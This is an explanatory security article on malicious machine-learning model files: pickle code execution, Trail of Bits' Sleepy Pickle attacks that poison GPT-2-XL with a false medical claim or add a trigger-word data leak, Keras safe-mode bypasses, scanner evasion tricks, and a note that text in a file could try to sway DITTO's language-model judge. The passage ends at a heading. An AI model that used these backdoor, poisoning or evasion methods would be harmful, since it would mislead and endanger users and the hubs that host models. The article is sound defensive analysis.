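# Malicious Model Files: Pickle, Keras Lambda Layers, Scanners and Safetensors

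## How loading a pickle file runs code, and how Sleepy Pickle uses it

A trained machine-learning model is mostly a very large collection of numbers, which its makers save to a file. Many makers share that file on a model hub, a public site for trained models, where anyone can download it and load it into their own program. Hugging Face is the largest hub. Several common file formats can hold instructions as well as numbers, and a program that loads such a file runs the instructions with the program's own access to the disk and network. An attacker who hides code (the payload) in a model file therefore only needs the victim to load it.

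Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *PICKLEBALL* that almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, a format that comes with Python. Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a related weakness in its Lambda layers, where a model's author can put arbitrary Python code. Defenders use scanners, which look for signs of malicious code in a file, and restricted loaders, which let a file use only functions and classes on an approved list. A replacement format, safetensors, stores arrays of numbers and a text header and has no instructions to execute.

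### What a saved model contains

Serialization means writing a program's objects to a file, and deserialization means rebuilding them from that file. What goes into a model file depends on how the author saved the model. PyTorch, the main library for developing models, recommends saving a "state dict", a dictionary that pairs names with tensors (arrays of numbers). In an example from PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), the state dict of a small normalization layer holds only a weight, a bias, a running mean, a running variance and a count of training batches. Whoever loads these values into a layer must already have the Python code that defines it. If the author saves the whole model object instead, the file also refers to the model's class.

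A state dict hardly needs a format that can run code, but PyTorch uses pickle because it was already available. The developers of Torch, PyTorch's predecessor in the programming language Lua, wrote their own serialization from scratch. In an early forum thread, *Is new serialization format documented?*, a developer explained that PyTorch relied on pickle instead, which was robust and followed Python's standards but gave the developers less control. Pickle also appealed to users. *Never a dill moment*, a March 2021 article by the security company Trail of Bits, mentions that it requires no extra software, handles custom objects and lets people pause training and resume it later.

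Pickle models are still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found only 9.3%, but they looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, so the two figures don't show a drop over one year. Newer projects are probably leaving pickle while many older pickle files stay in use. Even among the newer repositories, the most popular pickle-based file had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

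### The pickle machine

A pickle file is a program. In the source code of their pickle tools, Python's developers call it "a program for a virtual pickle machine". This machine is an interpreter inside Python that reads the file's instructions, called opcodes, once each from first to last. It keeps objects on a stack, a pile that opcodes add to and remove from, and in a memo, a numbered store for objects the program will need again, such as a list that occurs twice in the data. At the STOP opcode, the machine halts and returns the object on top of the stack.

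This machine is very limited, with no loops, conditions or arithmetic. A pickle program also has no subroutines of its own, but it can have Python call a function, so the statement in the same source comments that the machine has no function calls is true only in a narrow sense.

For plain data it never needs to. Trail of Bits traced the loading of a short list that contained a number, a string and a small dictionary. The opcodes pushed the pieces onto the stack, put them together and stopped. A tensor is another matter, because pickle has no opcode for tensors, or for any other class that a library defines. For these it stores directions for rebuilding the object, and the directions use a few more powerful opcodes:

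- GLOBAL reads two strings from the file, the name of a module (a unit of Python code) and the name of something inside it. The machine imports that thing and pushes it onto the stack. Usually it is a callable, meaning any function or class that Python can call.
- STACK_GLOBAL does the same, but takes the two names from the stack. It belongs to a later version of the format.
- REDUCE takes a callable and a tuple of arguments (a fixed sequence of values) off the stack, calls the one with the other, and pushes the result.
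- BUILD takes an object and a saved state. If the object has a method named `__setstate__`, the machine calls it with the state. Otherwise it writes the state straight into the object's attributes.

Qin and colleagues sort the sensitive opcodes into those that import, invoke or alter, and they list several more of each type. The four above are enough to follow what happens when a pickle file is loaded.

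These opcodes all have legitimate uses. A class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which tells pickle how to save its objects. When Python saves such an object, it calls this method, which returns a callable and its arguments, sometimes with a state for BUILD to apply. Pickle writes these into the file, and the pickle machine calls the callable when it loads the file. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from disk, along with the name of the file to read. The loader needs a call like this to rebuild the tensor.

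Nothing requires the callable to be related to the object. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, unpickling by default imports any class or function it finds in the data. Pickle stores functions by name, without their code, so a file cannot directly include a new function. But an attacker can still supply new code as a string, because the victim's computer already has Python's standard library, parts of which can run source code from a string. Importing a module can also be enough, as Trail of Bits pointed out, since Python runs a module's top-level code when it first imports it.

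Python's developers have long known that loading untrusted pickles is unsafe. Up to version 2.2, REDUCE could call only functions marked as safe. Version 2.3 removed this check, a change the developers described in the source comments as the "abandonment of any pretense" that loading pickles from untrusted parties might be safe. They explained that nobody had done a security analysis good enough to guarantee safety, and that no use of pickle justified the effort of doing one. The documentation now opens by warning users to unpickle only data they trust.

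### A stream that prints a word

Suppose that a pickle file contains five instructions, and that a program loads it with the line `model = pickle.load(file)`.

| Step | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL | Imports Python's ordinary `print` function | `print` |
| 2 | A string opcode | Pushes the text "hello" | `print`, `"hello"` |
| 3 | TUPLE1 | Wraps the text in a tuple of arguments | `print`, `("hello",)` |
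| 4 | REDUCE | Calls `print("hello")`; the word appears on the screen | `None` |
| 5 | STOP | Hands the top object back to the program | empty |

Python prints the word at step 4, while it is still inside `pickle.load` and before the name `model` refers to anything. The program receives an object only after step 5, here `None`, which is what `print` returns. Checking that `model` really is a model before using it, or testing the model's answers, therefore happens too late to stop the code from running.

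An attacker would also want the file to load as the expected object rather than `None`. In 2021, Trail of Bits added a print call to a pickle of the short list described earlier. Loading the altered file printed "Hello World!" and then produced the same list, so someone who looked only at the list would have found nothing wrong.

### Where the stream sits in a PyTorch file

Since version 1.6, PyTorch's save function has by default written an uncompressed ZIP archive rather than a bare pickle. The pickle stream is in an entry named `data.pkl`. PyTorch stores the raw blocks of numbers, which it calls storages, outside the pickle, each in its own file in a folder named `data`. Two small entries record a version number and the byte order of the computer that saved the model.

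Most of the archive is therefore inert. When PyTorch loads it, the pickle machine runs `data.pkl`, which describes how to assemble the objects, and fills them with numbers from the `data` folder. The risk is in `data.pkl`. Saving only a state dict, as PyTorch advises, does not remove the risk, because the dictionary is still stored as a pickle and an attacker can add opcodes to any pickle. PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, does reduce the risk.

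### From attacking the computer to altering the model

*Never a dill moment* introduced Fickling, a tool that turns a pickle file back into readable Python. Fickling has its own pickle machine, which works out symbolically what a file would do without running it. It can flag suspicious calls, and it can also insert code into a file, which is useful to people who test defences. The article already suggested a subtler attack, in which a payload could change the model as it loaded, and only at certain hours or on certain machines. Trail of Bits wrote to PyTorch's maintainers about the risks of sharing pickled models. The maintainers replied that they would consider adding more warnings, and that users had to judge whether to trust a third party's model.

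In June 2024, Trail of Bits named the subtler attack Sleepy Pickle and gave three demonstrations of it. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* first describes a practical difficulty, which is that the author of an ordinary payload knows nothing about the computer it will run on. The owner may run the model in a sandbox, which cuts it off from the rest of the system, or behind a firewall that stops it from sending anything out. A payload that changes the model has less need to get past these barriers, because the application will deliver the model's output to users anyway.

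The payload can do this in two ways. It can overwrite some of the weights so that the model itself gives different answers. Or it can leave the weights alone and replace one of the model object's methods, which Python allows at any time. The new method then receives every input to the model and can change every output.

The first demonstration altered the weights of GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, to insert the false claim that drinking bleach cures the flu while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge intact. Trail of Bits used a modified form of Rank-One Model Editing, a method for changing a single fact in a language model. The original method replaces one of the model's weight matrices, *W*, with *W* + *uv*ᵀ, where *u* and *v* are vectors. If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, the change can be stored as *m* + *n* numbers instead of the *mn* needed for the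 full matrix. Small edits were important for stealth, and Trail of Bits reports that its patch could add less than 0.1% to the size of the file. The payload also checked the computer's time zone to determine whether to act.

The 0.1% figure makes the attack look somewhat stealthier than it is. GPT-2-XL takes up about 6 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so 0.1% is 6 megabytes. In PyTorch's layout, an addition of several megabytes to `data.pkl` could be conspicuous, since that entry normally holds little beyond names and instructions.

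The other two demonstrations replaced a method. One targeted the kind of model that businesses use to summarize documents and meetings. The new method recorded the private data that users submitted and watched for a secret trigger word. When an attacker later submitted a document containing that word, the summary included the stolen data. Trail of Bits argues that firewalls and tools against data leaks cannot prevent this, since the data leaves through the application's own public interface. That seems right, though the attacker must reach the same running copy of the model as the victims, or one that shares its storage. The other demonstration targeted browser applications that summarize web pages. Its new method added malicious links to the summaries, where users might well trust them.

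Part 2 of Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* presents Sticky Pickle, a variant that survives when someone modifies the model and saves it again. It also disguises its code so that scanners and human readers have trouble recognizing it.

### How well the claims hold up

Sleepy Pickle's payload stays on disk inside the pickle file for as long as the file does, but the altered model is not written to disk unless someone saves the model again. The best-known claim about the attack is that it leaves no trace on disk. Dark Reading's *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models* repeated this as "no trace of malware is left to the disk", which is wrong. Trail of Bits is more careful in part 2, saying there is no trace "outside of the infected pickle file".

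The same distinction limits a related claim, that a static comparison cannot detect the changes. This is true if the comparison covers only the stored weights, which are identical to the originals. But comparing the whole file with the publisher's clean copy, for example by checksum, will show that the two differ. This check requires a clean copy, and it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

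Trail of Bits also lists the advantages of Sleepy Pickle over uploading a model that is malicious from the start. The advantage is doubtful in the bleach example, because an attacker could publish the edited weights directly, in a file with no suspicious code for a scanner to find. The case is stronger for attacks that replace a model's methods, which edited weights cannot do, and for payloads that act only in chosen places. A malicious pickle does not have to contain a model. Trail of Bits notes that it can corrupt other models if a program loads them together.

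The Trail of Bits posts are demonstrations. They do not report how often GPT-2-XL repeated the claim about bleach, how much of its other knowledge the model kept, or how many scanners missed the files. They show that skilled people made the technique work at least once, which is often enough to justify a security warning but not enough to estimate how reliable the attack would be against a model in real use.

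Part 1 calls pickle scanning and restricted loaders "ineffective defenses" that dedicated attackers can get around, yet part 2 advises readers who cannot avoid pickle to scan their files with Fickling, the company's own tool. The two positions can be compatible, since a scan that a determined attacker can beat may still catch a careless one, and both parts put safer formats such as safetensors first. But part 1 presents no test of either defence, and it treats them alike although they work differently. A scanner has to recognize something bad in the file, while a restricted loader works at the import step, refusing any callable that is not on its allowlist before REDUCE can call it.

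It is less clear whether anyone has used Sleepy Pickle in a real attack. The malicious models researchers have described do cruder things. Kellas and colleagues mention payloads that collect details about the computer, steal credentials or open a reverse shell, a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine. More recently, in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) examined 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between late March and early May 2026. They found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Thirty ran code or started processes that a model doesn't need, 14 set up remote access or other outside connections, and some did both. By 19 August, Ali and Case had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones. They report no payload that altered a model.

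Ali and Case's method could easily have missed a Sleepy Pickle attack, however. Their system, ModelShield, loads each model and monitors its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it wants to open a file, start a process or connect to a network. It sorts these into eight classes of attack, none of which is tampering with the model. Overwriting numbers already in memory, or swapping one Python method for another, can be done without any unusual system call. A side experiment was a slightly better test, because it used ordinary scanners, which read a file without loading it and can in principle detect the imports that a Sleepy Pickle relies on. Ali and Case ran these scanners over 10,000 of the models and checked the flagged files by hand. They confirmed that eight were malicious, and they do not describe any of them as changing a model's behaviour. That is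 a small sample, and the scanners might also have missed a well-disguised payload.

There are no reports of Sleepy Pickle being used in the wild, which is weak evidence that it hasn't been. A file that Ali and Case found in March 2026 suggests why attackers might not have bothered with it. The file posed as a language model whose weights should have come to about 300 megabytes, but it was 10.2 kilobytes long and contained a reverse shell and no usable model. It was downloaded 108 times in three days before they caught it. A reverse shell gives the attacker a command line on the victim's computer as soon as the file loads, whereas Sleepy Pickle benefits the attacker only if the victim then puts the model into service.

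## Keras Lambda layers and the limits of safe mode

An attacker can hide a reverse shell in a Keras model, as in a pickle file, by using a convenience feature called the Lambda layer. Keras users describe a neural network as a set of connected layers, and another framework (TensorFlow, PyTorch or JAX) does the calculations. Most networks need only the layers that come with Keras. For operations that these layers don't cover, users can add a Lambda layer, which turns any Python expression into a layer. *Lambda layer*, a page in the Keras documentation, gives an example that squares its input.

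The function in a Lambda layer exists only in its author's program, so Keras saves the function's bytecode, the compiled instructions that the Python interpreter runs, with the model. A Lambda layer can therefore contain a new function, which a pickle file cannot do directly. The function can run before anyone uses the model to make a prediction, because Keras passes placeholder inputs through the layers while it rebuilds the model.

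The documentation warns that saved bytecode is "fundamentally non-portable and potentially unsafe". It says people should load Lambda layers only in the environment where they saved them. The maintainers recommend these layers for simple operations and quick experiments. For anything more advanced, they advise writing a subclass of Keras's Layer class, which can save its settings without its code.

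### The two file formats

Keras now saves models as `.keras` files. TensorFlow's *Save, serialize, and export models* explains that these are ZIP archives containing a `config.json` text file that describes the model, a file of weights, and a small file of metadata such as the Keras version. An entry in `config.json` might name the class `Dense` in the module `keras.layers` and set its number of units to 64. To load the model, Keras imports each class, builds a layer from the settings, connects the layers and fills in the weights. The archive holds no code for custom classes. Posit, which publishes an R version of Keras, advises users to register these classes so that Keras can find them when it loads the model.

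Older models use HDF5, a general format for scientific data, with the extension `.h5`. A single `.h5` file can hold the model's structure, weights and training settings. Keras 3 treats this as a legacy format but still loads it, with a warning. The weights inside a `.keras` archive are also in HDF5.

### Safe mode and CVE-2024-3660

Before version 2.13 (2023), Keras loaded Lambda layers without checking them, and their code ran with the same permissions as the program that loaded the model. The CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) recorded this behaviour as CVE-2024-3660. Version 2.13 had already introduced safe mode, which is on by default and stops loading with an error if a `.keras` file contains a Lambda layer with embedded code. The check did not cover `.h5` files or SavedModel, TensorFlow's own format.

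The center advised users to upgrade, leave safe mode on, use the newer format and take models only from trusted sources. It said anyone who had to run an older version in a sandbox should keep valuable data out of the sandbox. It also suggested that hubs scan for models with unsafe features and either block or flag them.

Google did not consider this a vulnerability, because TensorFlow's security documentation already warned that using an untrusted model amounts to running untrusted code. The CERT Coordination Center published its note anyway, to give users a clear reason to upgrade. It argued that many newcomers might reasonably expect a model loaded with a trusted library to run only that library's code.

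### Five ways past safe mode

The first version of safe mode checked for little besides embedded Python code. The code quoted in OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, rejects an object if its class name marks it as a lambda function. This check misses models that do harm without embedded code.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) showed that Keras's safe mode could be bypassed. A model's `config.json` could name a function from outside Keras in place of a layer. If the name led to an ordinary Python function, Keras checked nothing further, and the file could also supply the function's arguments. Keras 3.9 fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-1550, in March 2025 by restricting imports to a short list of trusted packages, mainly Keras's own.

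The new list approved whole packages, including all of Keras, which contains utility functions as well as layers. One of these functions downloads files. Andrey Polkovnichenko of the security company JFrog found that a Lambda layer could refer to this function by name and choose both what to download and where to save it (CVE-2025-8747). Safe mode allowed the layer because it contained no embedded code. An attacker could use the download to overwrite an existing file, and overwriting the right file is often enough to take over a computer.

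Digregorio and colleagues found a more direct way to exploit the same gap. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how a configuration could call the Keras function that turns safe mode off. A Lambda layer later in the same archive could then load with its embedded code. The designers had assumed that a file could not change the settings of the check being run on it. To fix these two flaws, the developers required anything imported by name to be a kind of object that Keras can save, and they blocked several internal utilities outright.

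According to OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), CVE-2025-9905 arose because Keras never passed the safe mode setting to the code that loads `.h5` files. Even if a user explicitly asked for safe mode, Keras would run the code in a Lambda layer without an error or a warning that it was ignoring the setting. The documentation did say that the setting applied only to the newer format. But when the person who reported the flaw asked several fellow security researchers, none expected Keras to silently ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation.

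Google's security team marked this report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and told Digregorio and colleagues that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. It added that the Keras team might disagree. The Keras team did disagree, and fixed the problem by extending safe mode to `.h5` files.

The most recent of the five, CVE-2026-12481, came from a safe mode setting that can be on, off or unset. Keras's ordinary loading function turns safe mode on by default, but other functions, which can rebuild a single layer from its configuration or copy a model, leave the setting unset. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12481* (2026) explains that the check treated an unset value as off. INCIBE does not list the ordinary loading function among the affected calls, so the main risk was probably to servers and other programs that accept layer configurations from outside. According to the security company Corgea,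 only an explicit "off" disables the check in the fixed version.

The flaws affect these versions:

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-3660 | Before 2.13 | 2.13 | CERT Coordination Center |
| CVE-2025-1550 | Before 3.9 | 3.9 | Digregorio and colleagues |
| CVE-2025-8747 | 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 | 3.11.0 | OSV |
| CVE-2025-9906 | 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 | 3.11.0 | INCIBE |
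| CVE-2025-9905 | 3.0.0 to 3.11.2 | 3.11.3 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-12481 | Before 3.12.3; 3.13.0 to 3.14.1 | 3.12.3 and 3.15.0 | OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) |

Some of these ranges are misleading. The range for CVE-2025-9905 starts at 3.0.0, but safe mode in the later 2.x versions did not check `.h5` files either, as the CERT Coordination Center had noted in 2024. A program that still uses Keras 2.15 therefore has no protection against a Lambda layer in an `.h5` file. Such programs were still common in March 2025. In the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out, Digregorio and colleagues counted 1.1 million downloads of 2.15.0 and 900,000 of 2.13.1, the highest counts after 3.9.0 itself. Automated systems make many of these downloads, so the figures don't measure how many people were exposed. For CVE-2026-12481, INCIBE lists only version 3.14.0, but OSV's much wider range is the safer guide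 when deciding whether to upgrade.

### A configuration file that chooses code

Loading a `.keras` file can run code, although people tend to think of the file as data because its `config.json` is written in JSON, which contains no instructions. The Keras loader reads the names of a module and an object inside it, imports the object, and calls it with arguments from the file. Pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes do the same. In both formats, the file determines which code runs and with what inputs, which makes it a kind of program even if all the code it calls is already on the victim's computer. Blocking Lambda layers with embedded bytecode removes only one of the things this program can do.

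The problem also affects Skops, a library for saving models from scikit-learn (a library for traditional machine learning). Skops describes a model's structure in JSON and asks the user to approve unfamiliar types. Digregorio and colleagues also examined Skops and found three flaws. In two of them, Skops checked certain names in the file and then acted on others.

Keras's developers have narrowed what a model file can load, from anything that Python can import, to anything in a few trusted packages, to objects that Keras can save. Each step blocked real attacks, but the remaining ones are harder to prevent because some genuine layers can do harm if they receive the wrong settings. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* describes how StringLookup, a layer that turns text into numbers, accepted the location of a vocabulary file, which a malicious model could use to read a file on the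 victim's computer or contact a remote address, even in safe mode. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) reports that TFSMLayer, which wraps a TensorFlow model, loaded outside models despite safe mode, and that an attacker's code could then run when the user asked for a prediction. The maintainers' release notes, *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, say that safe mode now blocks this layer unless the user explicitly opts out.

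TorchModuleWrapper, which lets a Keras model include a PyTorch component, has had two reported vulnerabilities. In versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2, it could run an attacker's code even with safe mode on. In July 2026, OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) reported that the wrapper had the same problem with unset values as CVE-2026-12481, and would load a pickle with PyTorch's restricted loader switched off. The entry's description lists 3.15.0 as vulnerable, but its version ranges list it as the fix, so it is unclear whether 3.15.0 is affected.

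Safe mode doesn't cover weight loading. According to GitLab, a crafted weights file could make Keras read another file on the computer and copy its contents into the model's tensors. Anyone who could query the model, or who received a re-saved copy, might then recover those contents.

Leaving out duplicates, GitLab lists one Keras advisory for 2024, seven for 2025 and eleven for 2026. Much of this increase is probably because more people are looking for flaws. No one had assigned a CVE to the `.keras` format before 2025, but Digregorio and colleagues found that the developers had already fixed at least one security flaw in it without an advisory. Many of the 2026 advisories concern exposed files or exhausted memory, which are less serious than running an attacker's code.

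Google's security team told the same researchers that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible". This is persuasive for a format that can rebuild almost any Keras object, because making it safe would require checking what every permitted class does with every possible setting. The argument is less persuasive for more restricted formats such as ONNX, which is used to exchange models between frameworks. ONNX allows only a limited set of predefined operations, and Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution unlikely there. However, ONNX cannot represent many scikit-learn models, and it suits running a model better than training one.

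### What safe mode is still good for

Safe mode stops the simplest attack, in which someone puts malicious code in a Lambda layer and saves the model as a `.keras` file. The ordinary loading function refuses such a file by default. Most of the bypasses required someone to study Keras's source code and write a configuration by hand, which is more effort than many attackers make. Still, attackers do target Keras users, and the MalHug project found 15 malicious Keras models.

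Safe mode also blocks harmless models, because it cannot distinguish a function that squares a number from one that opens a reverse shell. The user can then either do without the model or turn safe mode off and trust everything in the file. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a model to Hugging Face with a Lambda layer that did nothing, and the hub labelled it "Unsafe".

The name "safe mode" may also give users too much confidence. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models and asked how comfortable they would be running certain lines of code. With safe mode off, the average rating for Keras was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 people were worried about arbitrary code execution. With it on, the average rose to 7.8 and only eight were worried. The sample was small, and some of the added confidence was justified because safe mode does reduce the risk. But most of those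 who had been worried no longer were, even though researchers had by then carried out the attack in several ways with safe mode on.

In mid-November 2026, the Keras package page listed version 3.15.1 as the current release, which is later than the fixes for all five bypasses. The maintainers still advise saving models in the `.keras` format and preferring Layer subclasses to Lambda layers for more advanced work. Programs that rebuild layers from other people's configurations should also explicitly turn on safe mode, because the July 2026 flaws affected calls that left it unset.

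## Scanners for malicious model files and what they miss

Safe mode takes effect while Keras is loading a model. A scanner inspects the file beforehand, so a hub can check models it will never run. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* lists picklescan, an open-source tool for pickle files, alongside a scanner from the security company Protect AI and the antivirus program ClamAV.

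### From file to verdict

A static scanner checks a pickle-based model without loading it. It first finds the pickle stream, which may mean unpacking an archive, and then reads the opcodes to list every callable the stream would import. Imports that use STACK_GLOBAL are harder to identify than those that use GLOBAL, because the scanner has to look back through earlier instructions to find the names. Finally, the scanner compares its list with a denylist, an allowlist or both.

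picklescan uses both. It rates an import as dangerous if it is on the denylist, harmless if it is on the allowlist, and suspicious if it is on neither. Hugging Face also displays the imports, so that users can judge the unfamiliar ones themselves. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, doubt that this helps much. Few users have the expertise, and people who keep seeing warnings about harmless models will stop reading them.

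Scanner warnings are common. Qin and colleagues looked at Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 files from popular repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found that all were harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images, and used `getattr`, an ordinary Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Scanners flag `getattr` because attackers can use it to reach something dangerous. But in *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) counted 3,775 uses of it in pickle models on Hugging Face and found no malicious ones.

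Protect AI's ModelScan uses a denylist and covers more formats than picklescan, including Keras's HDF5 files and TensorFlow's SavedModel. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, instead uses an allowlist that by default permits only a few of Python's built-in types. Almost every real model needs something from a machine-learning library, so Fickling flags it.

### Callables missing from the denylist

A denylist can only catch functions its maintainers thought to include. Picklescan's denylist omitted pip, Python's package installer, so a pickle file could use it to install a malicious package without being flagged (CVE-2025-1716). Sonatype reported this flaw and three others, and picklescan's maintainers had fixed all four by version 0.0.23.

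Even a complete blocklist helps only if the scanner matches names correctly. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes CVE-2025-10157, in which picklescan compared full module names with its list, so it rated imports from modules inside a forbidden package as "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". JFrog calls this a complete bypass, which slightly overstates the flaw, since the scanner still warned users. The warning protected only those who acted on it. Version 0.0.31 fixed the flaw in September 2025.

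To estimate how much scanners miss, Liu and colleagues searched Python's standard library and three popular scientific libraries for functions that a pickle file could misuse, and found 133. They tested picklescan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5 and the online scanners of Hugging Face and Protect AI. Protect AI's online scanner did best but still missed 89% of the functions, and the others missed nearly all of them. The researchers built their list by looking for overlooked functions, so these percentages are a poor guide to the share of actual attacks that would get through. But an attacker who is willing to search can find many functions that the scanners miss. Protect AI has since updated its scanner in response to some of the reports.

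JFrog, which sells its own scanner, still prefers a well-maintained denylist. It argues that strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to turn the checks off. Fickling's results make that worry understandable, though they come from an unusually short allowlist.

### Streams that the scanner never opens

Machine-learning libraries accept models in many file formats, partly so that old files keep working. A scanner has to read each format the same way the library does. Two of picklescan's flaws came from relying on file extensions. In CVE-2025-1889, picklescan used extensions to decide which files inside a PyTorch archive to scan, so it missed a second pickle with an unusual extension that PyTorch would still load. CVE-2025-10155 affected ordinary pickle files with an extension typical of PyTorch. picklescan tried to read them as PyTorch archives, failed and never checked their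 contents, while PyTorch correctly handled them as ordinary pickles. Version 0.0.23 fixed the first flaw and version 0.0.31 the second.

Liu and colleagues identified 22 loading paths, the routes by which one of five libraries gets from a model file to a pickle stream. All four scanners missed 19 of them. The researchers used a payload that every scanner recognises in a plain pickle file, so the failures must have come from the packaging.

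At least one attacker seems to have noticed one of the paths in Liu and colleagues' study, an old PyTorch layout. In March 2026, Ali and Case found a file that used this layout and contained a reverse shell. They believe it was the first real attack to use the layout.

They also tested newer scanners on variants from the same study. picklescan 1.0.4 caught 11 of 15 variants that called different functions, but only 3 of 10 that mostly varied the packaging. This makes sense because a maintainer can close a gap in a denylist by adding a name, but has to write new code to unpack a new kind of packaging.

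In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained reverse shells and that the hub had not flagged. The technique, which ReversingLabs called nullifAI, is often cited as an example of this kind of evasion. The models were packed as 7z archives instead of the usual ZIP, which is probably why picklescan missed them. But PyTorch's standard loading function cannot open 7z archives either, so a victim would have had to unpack the file first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of a method than a finished attack.

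### Files that the scanner misreads

The second, more serious feature of the nullifAI models was that their pickle streams were broken shortly after the payload. picklescan checked that a stream was valid before looking for dangerous calls, so it stopped with an error. The pickle machine does no such check, so the payload had already run by the time loading failed. ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless file of its own, which picklescan flagged when intact but not when broken. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of hearing about them and changed picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

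An off-by-one error caused a similar failure. To interpret STACK_GLOBAL, picklescan searched the earlier instructions for two names, but its search range was one position too short (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-1788*, 2026). If a name was in the skipped position, the scanner found only one name and stopped with an error. ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner had the same problem. picklescan 0.0.27 fixed the flaw, which did not get its number, CVE-2025-71325, until June 2026. When Ali and Case tested a file that used the flaw, picklescan 1.0.4 caught it but ModelScan 0.8.8 did not.

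CVE-2026-53875 arose from a subtle difference in how picklescan and PyTorch read a file. PyTorch identifies some of its files by a fixed number near the beginning. According to GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026), picklescan looked for this number among the integers written in the file, whereas PyTorch runs a short pickle and uses the number it returns. A malicious file could therefore produce the number by running code, and picklescan would not find the number. Version 1.0.3 of picklescan fixes the flaw, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53875* (2026).

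JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. This would have stopped the broken nullifAI streams and the files behind CVE-2025-10156, which were ZIP archives with wrong checksums that PyTorch ignores but that made picklescan stop scanning. The rule can also remove harmless models. In Qin and colleagues' benchmark, ModelScan gave no verdict on 218 of 1,051 models, most of them harmless. Nor does the rule help when a scanner misses a stream without reporting an error, because the report then looks clean.

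### Error rates in three tests

Three studies from 2026 compared scanners on files that the researchers believed they knew to be malicious or harmless. Ali and Case used 84 malicious and 252 harmless models that Kellas and colleagues had collected to test PickleBall, their restricted loader. Qin and colleagues combined these models with 715 others to make the benchmark PickleBench. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues created 170 synthetic files for *Beyond F1* (2026) and grouped them into 145 families so that renamed copies of one file would not count several times.

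The table shows the share of malicious files each scanner missed, then the share of harmless files it flagged. The last row covers the malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face.

| Test | Malicious / harmless | picklescan | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case, PickleBall's models | 84 / 252 | 6% / 6% | 11% / 6% | 98% / 100% |
| Qin and colleagues, PickleBench | 92 / 959 | 0% / 28.7% | 8.4% / 4.9% | 1.2% / 99.5% |
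| Lan and colleagues, synthetic families | 70 / 65 | not tested | 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% |
| Ali and Case, models found on the hub | 41 / none | 44% | 71% | 20% |

ModelScan's perfect score in the third row is misleading because it excludes files for which the scanner returned no verdict. Lan and colleagues had 135 families with a known status, but ModelScan returned verdicts for only 67 of them, and the rest included 48 malicious families. Time limits probably don't explain the missing verdicts, since 95% of ModelScan's runs finished within about 16 seconds and the limit was 60 seconds.

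Fickling and ModelAudit, another open-source scanner, caught all 48. But Fickling flagged every labelled family that it judged, harmless or not, so its result doesn't show that it can tell malicious files from harmless ones. ModelAudit did little better, flagging 60 of the 65 harmless families. Lan and colleagues point out that many of these warnings were correct in a narrower sense, because the files contained constructs that could run code. A cautious company might want to know that, but it would still have to decide which files to trust.

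In an earlier test by Qin and colleagues, picklescan raised 177 false alarms on 706 harmless models, a rate of 25%. The sample consisted of 685 models with no valid scan result on Hugging Face and the 21 that the hub had wrongly labelled unsafe. It included none of the 5,840 files labelled safe, so the rate for all popular models could be much lower.

Qin and colleagues designed their scanner, DITTO, to reduce false alarms without missing attacks. DITTO lets the library's own loader find the pickle stream, then intercepts the stream and simulates the pickle machine without making any risky call. It records how each unfamiliar callable would be used, removes routine steps, and gives the rest to a language model to judge. This lets it distinguish a `getattr` that fetches part of a YOLO model from one that fetches a command.

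On PickleBench, DITTO detected all 92 malicious models and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, averaged over three runs. It took about 4 seconds per model, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the other scanners. The result is promising, but the same researchers built both the scanner and the benchmark, which includes nine attacks they designed to expose weaknesses in the other tools. DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on which language model it uses. It missed 24 malicious models with GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default DeepSeek model, but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Attackers could also add text to a model file to try to make the language model approve it. Qin and colleagues tried this once, and DITTO still flagged the file.

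### Watching what a model does

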